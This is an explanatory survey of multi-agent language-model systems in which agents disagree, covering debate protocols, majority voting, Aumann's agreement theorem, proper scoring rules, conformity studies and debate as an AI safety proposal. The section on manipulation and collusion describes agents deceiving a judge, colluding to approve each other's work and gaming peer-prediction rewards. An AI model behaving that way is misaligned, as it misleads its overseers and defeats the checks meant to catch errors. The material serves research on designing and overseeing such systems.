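# Multi-agent AI systems that press agents with conflicting goals to revise their views: designs and failures

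## What a designer chooses when AI agents are made to disagree

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents work on one task and exchange messages. An agent is an AI model, usually a language model, running with its own instructions and memory and, in some systems, its own reward. Many of these systems divide the work, so that one agent plans and another writes. In others, the designer sets the agents against each other by giving them different evidence, telling them to defend opposite answers, or rewarding them for opposite results. The designer hopes that their objections will expose mistakes a single agent would miss. Courts, scientific peer review and betting markets rest on a similar hope, and they have familiar problems, such as advocates who mislead and referees who approve each other's work too easily.

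Suppose a programmer has changed the refund code in a shop's software, and three agents, A, B and C, must report whether the change contains a bug. The designer has to decide what would make the agents disagree, what earns a reward, and whose answer counts.

### Sources of disagreement, rewards and decisions

Three copies of one model, given the same instructions and the same code to review, are the easiest arrangement to set up and the least likely to produce useful disagreement. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposal for recording how AI systems reason, explains that repeated answers from one model come from closely related probability distributions, so their agreement may reflect the model's tendencies rather than the facts. A designer can instead give the agents different information, so that agent A reads the changed lines, agent B sees the test results, and agent C has the record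 of past failures. The designer can also use models with different training, which may also give different answers, or assign roles. Chang and Chang argue that instructing an agent to attack the change alters the distribution, so that objections which were improbable in a neutral reading become probable. Those objections are not necessarily good, and Chang and Chang treat the quality of the exchange as something to measure. Finally, the designer can oppose the rewards, so that A earns a point if the final verdict is "bug" and B earns it if the verdict is "no bug".

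During training, an agent's reward is a number, and the training procedure makes behaviour that earned a high number more frequent. A system built from already trained models often has no such number, only an instruction that the agent wins if the judge picks its side. In either case, the designer can favour winning, accuracy, agreement, or none of these. Winning is easy to observe. Checking accuracy requires someone to find out the right answer eventually. Agreement takes almost no effort to check, but the agents can reach it without looking at the code.

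The simplest way to decide between disagreeing agents is a majority vote. If each agent is right on 80% of changes and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right on about 90%. If the three always err together, the vote is right on 80%, no better than a single agent. A judge, human or model, can weigh the agents' reasons instead of counting votes, but the decision then depends on the judge being right. The designer can also wait a month and see whether refunds go wrong. That evidence is harder to dispute, but it comes late and doesn't reveal bugs that no customer has triggered.

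### Whose belief should move

Belief revision is a change in the answer or probability that an agent or judge gives after reading an argument or evidence. In some designs, the disagreeing agents revise their own beliefs. For example, three agents each answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again. The exchange has helped if their second answers are right more often than their first. In other designs, the best known being debate before a judge, the agents argue to win and only the judge revises. One agent might argue throughout that a program has a bug while another argues that it has none.

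It is easy to measure the wrong thing, because an advocate that never gives way has done its job. Its stated position doesn't show how it would have answered a neutral question. In a group whose agents are meant to revise their answers, an agent that never gives way, whatever the others show it, makes the exchange pointless. The two designs also carry different risks. A revising agent may drop a correct answer merely because the others hold a different one, while a judge may side with whichever advocate argues better.

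### How far evidence should move a belief

An agent that can put numbers on the evidence can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to revise its view. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes to the refund code contain a bug, and a test fails on 90% of the buggy changes and, by accident, on 15% of the sound ones. Out of 100 changes, it fails on 18 buggy ones and 12 sound ones. A failed test therefore raises the probability of a bug from 20% to 18/30, or 60%. The calculation is quicker in odds. The starting odds of a bug are 1 to 4, and a failure is six times as likely with a bug as without one, so the odds after a failure are 6 to 4, or 60%.

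Suppose A and B each report a failed test to C. If they ran different tests whose accidental failures are independent, C should multiply the odds by six twice, which gives 36 to 4, or 90%. If they ran the same test, the second report adds nothing and C should stay at 60%. An agent that cannot tell the cases apart will be wrong in one of them, however carefully it reasons.

An advocate's bare claim is weaker evidence than either report. If A is instructed to argue "bug" on every change, A will assert a bug just as often when the change is sound as when it is faulty. The claim therefore multiplies the odds by one, and the judge should stay at 20%. The judge should instead be moved by evidence that A could not easily have produced for a sound change, such as a specific order for which the program refunds the wrong amount.

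### Why honest agents cannot go on disagreeing

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two honest people who share a prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any private evidence, cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge. This is a strong condition, because each must know the other's probability, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. If the two trust each other, they can meet it by telling each other their probabilities.

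Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally probable at the start. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2 without having to describe any evidence. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

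One exchange may not be enough. If neither person knows how many tosses the other made, a report of 2/3 could rest on one toss or on four, and they may have to trade revised numbers several times before the numbers meet. Nor is it enough that each merely knows the other's number. An example of Aumann's carries over to the refund code:

- Four situations are equally probable, and the change has a bug in situations 1 and 4.
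- A can tell only whether the situation is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4.
- B can tell only whether it is situation 4.
- In fact it is situation 1.

A puts the probability of a bug at 1/2 and B puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's number without being told, but they still differ because B cannot rule out situation 3, in which A would be unsure whether B's number was 1/3 or 1. Announcing the numbers removes this obstacle. When B announces 1/3, both can rule out situation 4, so in situation 3 A would now be certain that there is no bug. When A then announces 1/2 again, B learns from the unchanged number that situation 3 is ruled out too, and moves to 1/2.

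Agreement of this kind need not be accurate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example that also fits the refund code. Say the program fails when exactly one of two settings is on, and each setting is independently on half the time. A sees one setting and B sees the other. Both agents report a 1/2 chance of failure from the start, so they agree and learn nothing, although they could have settled the question by telling each other what they saw.

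Frongillo and his co-authors prove that agreement brings accuracy when the two agents' bodies of information are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and remain so as the conversation narrows the possibilities. "Accuracy" here means closeness to what the pair would conclude from all their evidence together, though that evidence may itself mislead. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends results of this type to learners that start with no shared prior and learn from data, under a technical condition of its own. Agents with different information have the most to teach each other, but when their pieces mean something only in combination, exchanging probabilities may teach them nothing, and a designer has to have them exchange the evidence itself.

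Aumann's theorem can help diagnose why agents disagree. If two agents still disagree after a long exchange, one of the theorem's assumptions has failed. They may have started from different priors, as models with different training might. They may not have shared enough information, which more discussion can fix. They may have different aims, in which case neither has much reason to trust the other's stated probability, and discussion alone will not bring them to agree. They may also reason badly, and Aumann allowed that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Opposed rewards deliberately create a conflict of aims, so designs that use them usually need a judge.

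### What the rules reward

Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. *Popular information*, the public introduction to the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, describes it as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. For AI agents, the mechanism covers who may say what, who decides, and what reward each agent gets. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each agent does best by reporting honestly when the others do.

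A mechanism can meet that last condition and still reward uninformative answers. Suppose that half of all code changes are buggy, that three agents inspect each change, that each agent's inspection is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and that an agent earns a point whenever its answer matches the majority. If the other two are honest, an honest agent earns the point on 84% of changes, while an agent that reports the opposite of what it found earns it on 48%. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the mechanism is incentive-compatible. But if all three answer "no bug" every time, each earns the point every time, and an agent that departs alone gets nothing for that change. This is also an equilibrium, and it earns the agents more points than honesty does, although their answers contain no information about the code. Equilibria like this one are a problem for peer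 prediction, which scores an agent by how well its report predicts another agent's.

When two agents have opposed rewards, as in a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no joint strategy can increase both rewards. The same is true if agent A earns a point for the verdict "bug" and agent B earns one for "no bug", because their rewards always add up to a fixed total, even though that total is one instead of zero.

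Where the truth comes out later, the designer can pay for accuracy directly, though the formula matters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a way to grade weather forecasters that would not tempt them to "hedge", that is, to forecast whatever scored well instead of what they expected. For a single yes-or-no question, the score that now bears his name is

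(Y − q)²

where q is the reported probability of a bug, Y is 1 if there turns out to be a bug and 0 if not, and a lower score is better. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the figure.) Take an agent that has seen the failed test and puts the probability at 60%. If it reports 0.6, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. In general, an agent whose true probability is p expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². It can do nothing about the first term, and the second disappears only when q equals p.

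A payment rule is a proper scoring rule if an agent earns the most on average by reporting the probability it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other report earns as much. Many rules that look sensible are not proper. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of penalizing an agent by the distance between the outcome Y (1 or 0) and its reported probability q. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 then expects to lose 0.48 by reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 by reporting 1, so it does best to claim certainty.

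A contest can also remove the incentive for honesty that a good scoring rule provides. Suppose three agents each think there is a 60% chance of a bug, and the designer gives a prize to the agent with the best Brier score, split equally if there is a tie. If all three report 60%, each gets a third of the prize. If one reports 70% instead, it wins the whole prize if there is a bug, which it believes is 60% likely.

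### Manipulation and collusion

An agent can also earn its reward by manipulating the judge or the other agents instead of answering the question well. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

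These definitions were written with human targets in mind, and parts of them are hard to apply when one machine influences another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts influence as manipulation when the target isn't fully aware of it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the four things to look at. Intent and awareness are difficult to establish in a model. Incentives are easier, because the designer can often identify them from how the mechanism rewards agents. An agent rewarded only for winning has an incentive to manipulate, whether or not we can say it intends to.

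A more practical definition of manipulation for these systems is persuasion by means that work whether or not the belief is true. When an agent argues that a code change is faulty, the test is whether the same move would have worked against a sound change. Showing the judge an order that produces a wrong refund would not have worked, because the judge can run the order and check. An invented test log or a confident tone might have worked anyway. Manipulation in this sense can lead a judge to the right answer, but only by luck.

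*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion is commonly called explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. It needs no plan, since agents that learn from rewards may find that colluding earns them more. Suppose A writes the refund code, B reviews it, and both earn a point when a change goes through. B can earn points for both of them by approving everything A submits. A need not deceive B, who may put the probability of a bug at 60% and approve the change anyway. Collusion requires a partner but, unlike manipulation, need not change anyone's beliefs. The two can also combine, as when A and B give a judge the same false story.

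Hammond and colleagues point out that many promising proposals for building safe AI rely on a lack of cooperation between systems. The obvious way to prevent cooperation is to give the agents opposed rewards, so that neither gains by colluding with the other. But each agent's reward then depends on persuading the judge, which gives it an incentive to manipulate the judge.

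## Copies of one model that read each other's answers

The simplest groups of revising agents consist of several copies of one language model, with no judge. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the version that many later studies follow. They called it debate, although no copy has a side to defend. It works like this:

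1. Each copy answers the question alone and writes out its reasoning. The copies have the same instructions, but a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the answers can differ.
2. A program adds the other copies' answers and reasoning to each copy's prompt, and asks the copy to use them as additional information in answering again.
3. The program repeats the second step for a set number of rounds. By then the copies have usually settled on one answer. If they have not, later studies take a majority vote.

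The copies get no reward for being right or for convincing the others. Only the instruction to consider the other answers pushes them to revise their own.

In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly counted 595 gems, while another made an algebra mistake and got 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy corrected the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. It accepted 595 one round later.

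Du and colleagues tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, mostly with three copies and two rounds of debate. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a majority vote 69% and debate 82%. On 100 grade-school word problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but the gap between voting and debate was about the size of the margins of error. Sometimes every copy started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer, which is impossible with a vote on the initial answers. Other groups settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Du and colleagues found the copies rather "agreeable". When a prompt made them more stubborn, they took longer to agree but reached better answers.

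### Why revision need not help

Part of the gain may come simply from having several answers. To measure that part, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a majority vote on the first answers, before any copy had read another's. They used five copies of each of two small models on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. Average accuracy was as follows:

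| Model | Single copy | Vote, no discussion | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Overall, two rounds of debate beat a single copy but not the vote, and more rounds lowered accuracy. On arithmetic, Qwen got 99% of problems right with the vote and 76% with two rounds of debate, the reverse of Du and colleagues' result. Debate beat the vote on some benchmarks, including a set of common-sense questions where Qwen scored 86% with debate and 83% with the vote.

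Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model. The model represents an agent's belief as a weight on each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. Each time the agent reads an answer, including its own last one, it adds one unit to that answer's weight. Suppose each of three agents has two units on the right answer and one on a wrong answer, so each answers correctly with probability 2/3. On average, each agent reads two right answers and one wrong one, which brings its average weights to four and two. Its expected probability of being right is still 2/3.

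The same holds for any starting weights. If an agent has weight a on the right answer out of a total of n, then p = a/n is its probability of answering correctly. If it reads N answers, each right with probability p, its expected new probability is

(a + Np) / (n + N) = (np + Np) / (n + N) = p.

The agents' beliefs behave like a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. They may change a lot in any one debate, but on average they get no closer to the truth.

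The comparison with voting is easier to see under a simpler rule, in which each of three agents adopts one of the three current answers at random in each round, possibly its own. The chance that an agent adopts an answer is therefore proportional to the number of agents who hold it. If two agents start out right and one wrong, then after one round all three are right with probability 8/27, two with probability 12/27, one with probability 6/27 and none with probability 1/27. The expected number of right agents is still two.

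The agents repeat this until they all agree. Let x be the probability that they end up agreeing on the right answer when two start out right. By symmetry, the probability when only one starts out right is 1 − x. Then

x = 8/27 + (12/27)x + (6/27)(1 − x),

which gives x = 2/3. A majority vote at the start would have been right for certain, so discussion has thrown away a third of the cases the group had already won. If only one agent starts out right, the vote is certainly wrong, while discussion reaches the right answer with probability 1/3.

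Whether voting or copying does better overall depends on how often the majority starts out right. If each agent is independently right on 80% of questions, voting gives the right answer on about 90% and copying on 80%. If each is right on only 40% and the wrong agents all share one wrong answer, voting gives the right answer on about 35% and copying on 40%. Discussion can therefore beat a vote on hard questions even when no agent learns anything from another's reasons.

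The theorem depends on the assumption that agents only count answers. If an agent reads a worked solution, finds the mistake in its own and switches, it is more likely to adopt a right answer than the number of agents giving that answer would predict, so the expected share of right answers rises. However, Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round.

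Choi and colleagues also showed how much a bias toward the truth would help. In one experiment, the program used the answer key to stop any copy from changing its answer once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, against 71% for ordinary debate. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so they also had a copy keep its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. This beat ordinary debate, but its average accuracy of about 76% after two rounds was still just below that of the plain vote.

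### What makes a copy change its answer

A copy that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice exam questions, to five copies of GPT-4o, then studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Starting from its own first answer, each copy answered again in three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing only the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

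Copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw the others' answers, and 51% when they also saw the others' reasoning. Comparing only the answers before and after discussion would have credited all of these changes to the discussion. How often copies changed their answers alone also depended heavily on the model, with rates of 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

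To find the effect of the other copies, Hao and colleagues looked at answers that a copy had kept when it reconsidered alone. In 29% of these cases, the copy switched to another copy's answer after seeing the other answers without any reasoning, which is a fairly pure form of conformity. The next table counts each change once, under the first condition that produced it.

| Condition | Changes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
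|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning as well | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Most of the improvement came from the copies reconsidering their answers alone. Reading the others' reasoning raised the accuracy of individual copies on the disputed questions from 42% after reconsidering alone to 46%. But the majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both conditions, because reading the reasoning corrected 107 wrong majorities and made 107 right ones wrong. The exchange also used 57% more text than reconsidering alone.

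Hao and colleagues found that the copies leaned toward right answers. After adjusting for how many others supported a copy's first answer, wrong copies adopted an available right answer 33% of the time, while right copies adopted a wrong one 24% of the time. This helped only to a limited extent, because about half of the copies that were wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone had no peer with a right answer.

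In a further test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of four peers were right. Accuracy rose from 6% with no right peer to 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. Copying the peers in proportion to their numbers would have given 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, so these copies followed the majority even more closely than they would under the martingale model. Such a group tends to use more computation to reach the answer that a vote would have given at the start.

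*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also finds that an agent is most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shares it, although the size of the effect varies widely between models and tasks. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compares unanimous groups with mixed ones and finds that unanimous wrong peers do more to mislead an agent than unanimous right peers do to correct one. Hao and colleagues found the opposite tendency, but when the copies' independent answers were mixed. An agent may therefore be most at risk of being misled when all its peers share an error, which copies of one model are prone to do.

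Models can be pressured into changing their answers without anything resembling a group. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a repeated wrong answer swayed models in 91.6% of cases in one condition, compared with 51.3% for a single named speaker. Models that gave up a right answer assigned the wrong one an average probability of 0.92. Some apparent deference to other agents may therefore be a response to text in the prompt.

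### The answer comes before the explanation

When a copy changes its answer, it usually writes an explanation, but that explanation may not be what caused the change. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models by forcing a copy to answer after it had read the others' messages but before it had written any reasoning, then comparing that answer with the one it eventually gave. As a control, the researchers did the same with copies that reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing other answers.

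When copies of Qwen3.5-9B changed their answers in debate, 65% of the new answers were already in place before the copy wrote any reasoning, compared with 22% in the control. The figures were 52% in debate and 35% in the control for Llama-3.1-8B, and 49% and 13% for Gemma-4-E4B. In many of these cases, reading the messages had already settled the copy's choice, and its explanation elaborated on that choice.

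The other agents' reasoning still has an effect. Batra and colleagues also showed copies either the answer alone or the reasoning alone, and measured how far each moved the odds between the copy's old answer and the peer's. The reasoning had more influence than the bare answer, though the balance varied by model. Hao and colleagues' results show that this influence is not enough to make debate useful, because an explanation can change an answer whether or not the explanation is correct.

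Batra and colleagues also found that debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote in two of the models, with a smaller and statistically inconclusive gain in the third. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate increased the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Over longer debates, the copies' errors became so closely linked that three copies provided roughly as much independent information as one. A designer who treats unanimity as a sign of accuracy will therefore accept many more wrong answers after a debate than before it.

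### Beliefs that return to an anchor

Older mathematical models also describe how people who influence one another come to agree. In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly moves toward the average of their neighbours' opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person is also pulled back toward their own initial opinion. Both rules only average existing opinions, so if three agents start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for the correct diagnosis, neither rule can take any of them above 0.5.

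Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, observed language models doing exactly that. They ran 90 discussions in which three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from its symptoms, with each copy reading one neighbour's answer in every round. To explain the runs that escaped the starting range, they gave each agent a hidden "anchor" b, an opinion that the agent may never have stated but that keeps pulling it. If x is the agent's probability for a diagnosis and y is its neighbour's, the next probability is

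x + α(y − x) + β(b − x),

where α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β that of the anchor. Suppose x is 0.4, y is 0.5, the anchor is 0.9, and both strengths are 0.3. The agent moves to 0.4 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.58, which is higher than either agent's starting opinion.

Pokharel and Dantu tested the anchor model on runs they had left out of the fitting, because more adjustable parameters always improve the fit to data already used. Of the three language models, it described only Llama-3.1-70B well, explaining 44% of the variation in the agents' moves, against about 5% for the older models. For Qwen3-32B it did no better on average than the older models, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse than a constant guess.

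Where an anchor exists, it can lead a group to a correct answer that none of its members gave at first, as in Du and colleagues' cases where every copy started out wrong. But the anchor reflects the model's training and may be wrong, and copies of one model are likely to have similar anchors. Anchors may also explain Hao and colleagues' unprompted changes, since a copy that reconsiders alone can also drift toward an answer it did not give at first.

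### Right majorities lost and wrong ones repaired

Discussion among copies of one model can change which questions they get right while barely changing their average accuracy. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, separately counted collapses, where a right majority becomes wrong, and corrections, where a wrong majority becomes right. When three copies of GLM-4.6 discussed 200 questions, six of the 152 right majorities collapsed and five of the 48 wrong ones were corrected, so accuracy fell only from 76% to 75.5%.

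In 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro with a range of models, Li and colleagues found 253 collapses, 149 of which began in the first round. How often a model changes its answers is a poor predictor of this risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.2%. One Qwen model lost almost half of its correct majorities.

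The obvious precaution is to keep the first majority answer and ignore the discussion. Li and colleagues replayed the debates with this rule and found that it prevented 251 collapses but gave up 804 corrections. Debate therefore clearly beat an initial vote on these questions, contrary to the averages in *Debate or Vote*. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that some of the corrections might have come from agents reconsidering alone. But in a follow-up with models that reason at length before answering, Li and colleagues found that private revision left fewer right answers than debate did. Whether reading other copies' answers helps seems to depend on the model and the questions, so a designer has to test debate against both an initial vote and private revision.

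### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Copies that start with different information have more to gain from talking, provided they don't lose that information along the way. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news issues into short factual statements and marked the ones that could change a judgment if left out. They gave each agent some of the facts and an initial position, then had the agents talk for three rounds. After each round, a language model checked which facts still appeared in what the agents wrote.

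With GPT-4.1 on the news issues, about a third of the critical facts had disappeared from the agents' messages after one round, and 68% to 73% after three, depending on which agents could read which others' messages. Gemini 3 lost about 35% to 38% and Qwen 3.5 about 29%. Meanwhile, the agents moved toward the same position. The measure counts only what agents write in a given round, so an agent may still have a missing fact in its instructions. But agents that never received the fact can learn it only from the messages. A designer who wants agents to pool their evidence could keep a shared list of facts outside the discussion, so that facts remain available even if no agent repeats them.

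### Making agents harder to move

One response to copies that conform too easily is to make them resist, and *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) examines six ways of doing so. Each model first answers alone and then learns that several peers unanimously prefer a different answer. Resistance is the rate at which the model keeps a right answer when the peers are wrong, and receptivity is the rate at which it accepts a right answer after starting out wrong. All six methods fell on one downward-sloping line, so any gain in resistance came with a loss of receptivity. Hao and colleagues found the same trade-off with an intervention that reduced copying whether or not the copied answer was right. It prevented both errors and corrections, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

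A designer can also change the tone of the exchange. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions about political and social issues, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, depending on the group. The hostile instructions told agents to stress-test each other's positions, and they then reported strong agreement in 10% to 19% of replies. Another model read the replies and mostly confirmed that they expressed the reported level of agreement.

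The agents rarely changed their positions. Depending on the group, 92% to 97% of their final choices matched their first. The questions asked for opinions and had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether hostility would improve accuracy. It does show that a designer can produce a transcript full of disagreement in which the agents hardly revise their views.

### Mixing models and answers

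Different models may make different mistakes, so a mixed group may be more likely to include a right answer. Du and colleagues tested this on 20 mathematics problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Google's Bard alone solved 11, and the two in debate solved 17, but the sample is too small to settle much. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, ran a more controlled test using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and then revised their answers. The researchers changed one feature of the group at a time and tested each setting on 100 puzzles. They found that the strength of the individual models and the diversity of the group mattered most, and that pressure from a majority suppressed independent corrections.

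Giving copies of one model different personas is an easier way to vary a group. Choi and colleagues tried it with roles such as doctor, mathematician and programmer. On medical questions, two rounds of debate scored 84%, compared with 82% for a vote, but on grade-school mathematics debate scored 80% and the vote scored 94%.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample more initial answers than the debate needs and start it with as many distinct ones as possible. They prove that this does not lower the chance of success, assuming that a debate never does worse when it starts with more distinct answers.

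Starting a debate from the most diverse first answers can make the result much worse. Suppose a model gives ten first answers, of which eight are right and two are wrong in different ways. Three answers drawn at random will be 80% right on average, but the three most diverse include only one right answer. If agents copy answers in proportion to their support, choosing the diverse set lowers the chance of a right consensus from 80% to 1/3. Diversity helps when the right answer is rare or when agents can recognise it. Zhu and colleagues found that debate worked better on harder benchmarks, where first answers varied more.

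### Stating confidence

Zhu and colleagues' second remedy lets agents favour the right answer by having each one report its confidence from 0 to 10 for the others to take into account. If one agent is right with confidence 8 and two are wrong with confidence 2 each, weighting by confidence gives the right answer 8/12 of the total weight instead of a third. An agent that copies in proportion to weight will adopt it with probability 2/3, and the martingale argument no longer applies. But if the right agent reports 5 and the wrong ones 9 each, the right answer's share falls to 5/23, or about 22%, which is less than the third it would have if confidence were ignored.

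Zhu and colleagues therefore train the agents to report confidence accurately. Apart from scaling, the reward is

z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w),

where w is the reported confidence expressed as a probability, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest reports. A further reward for right answers teaches the agents to make use of each other's reports. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. The change to Du and colleagues' protocol is larger than it looks, because the agents now have a reward for accuracy and the training requires questions with known answers.

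Showing agents each other's confidence seems to do little if the models haven't been trained to report it. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, letting agents see each other's scores brought limited gains, and Du and colleagues found that copies reported high confidence in every answer when asked. A copy that has just conformed to a wrong answer may also be very sure of it, so its confidence before the discussion is probably more useful. Track records may be another way to weight answers. In all three of Batra and colleagues' models, an agent's stated track record influenced the others more than its professional status did, so a designer who has kept real records could supply them.

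### An assigned challenger

Evidence is mixed on whether one dissenter makes other agents more likely to disagree with the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that conformity fell on visual tasks when a few peers answered correctly, but on multiple-choice questions a single correct peer increased conformity in most of the models tested. A peer who gave a different wrong answer from the rest of the group reduced conformity.

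Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO uses an assigned challenger on realistic problems. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that begin with a few sentences about a patient. The system asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis, while another model reveals each finding only on request. Inside MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors:

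- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests.
- Dr. Checklist checks the panel's work for errors and inconsistencies.

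With OpenAI's o3 model and no budget limit, the panel diagnosed 81.9% of cases correctly at an average test cost of $4,735. The same model with a short, simple prompt reached 78.6% at $7,850. For o3, the saving was statistically significant but the gain in accuracy was not. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points across models, with larger gains for weaker models.

Those figures compare the whole panel with a simple prompt, so they don't measure Dr. Challenger's own contribution. Nori and colleagues list five variants of the system, but none removes only Dr. Challenger. One diagnoses immediately, one may only ask questions, one has a budget, one has no budget, and one combines several panels.

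The evidence for Dr. Challenger's role comes from Nori and colleagues' reading of cases where the panel and the plain model disagreed. The panel often looked for evidence against its current diagnosis and changed course, which they attribute to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger together. In their most detailed example, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer, and Dr. Hypothesis rather than Dr. Challenger raised the possibility of a toxin in the first round.

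A later version appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2026. In *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Revell (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The Chinese technology site DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) puts the figures at about 83% for the system and 36% for the physicians, who were free to consult references. A comparison with physicians doesn't show which part of the panel made the difference. DoNews, too, supports the value of the challenger by citing cases that the researchers reviewed, in which plain models had stuck to a first impression.

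Measuring Dr. Challenger's effect would require running the same panel on the same cases without that role. A second run should replace Dr. Challenger with a neutral reviewer that writes just as much, because copies change many answers merely by reconsidering. Dr. Challenger can also propose tests, which the copies in Du and colleagues' protocol cannot do. The model that answers the panel's requests reports the result in the patient's file or, if there is none, makes up a realistic one that fits the case. Either way, the result comes from outside the panel. If Dr. Challenger does improve the panel's accuracy, the new evidence may matter more than the dissent. Separating the two effects would require letting the neutral reviewer propose tests too.

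## Two advocates and the rule for choosing a winner

None of the groups described so far rewards an agent for defeating another. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed doing exactly that, as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Their debate works like this:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
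3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most useful true things.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), agent A's expected reward is p, the probability that the judge picks A, and agent B's is 1 − p. After training, the designer can stop at the second step and use the answer.

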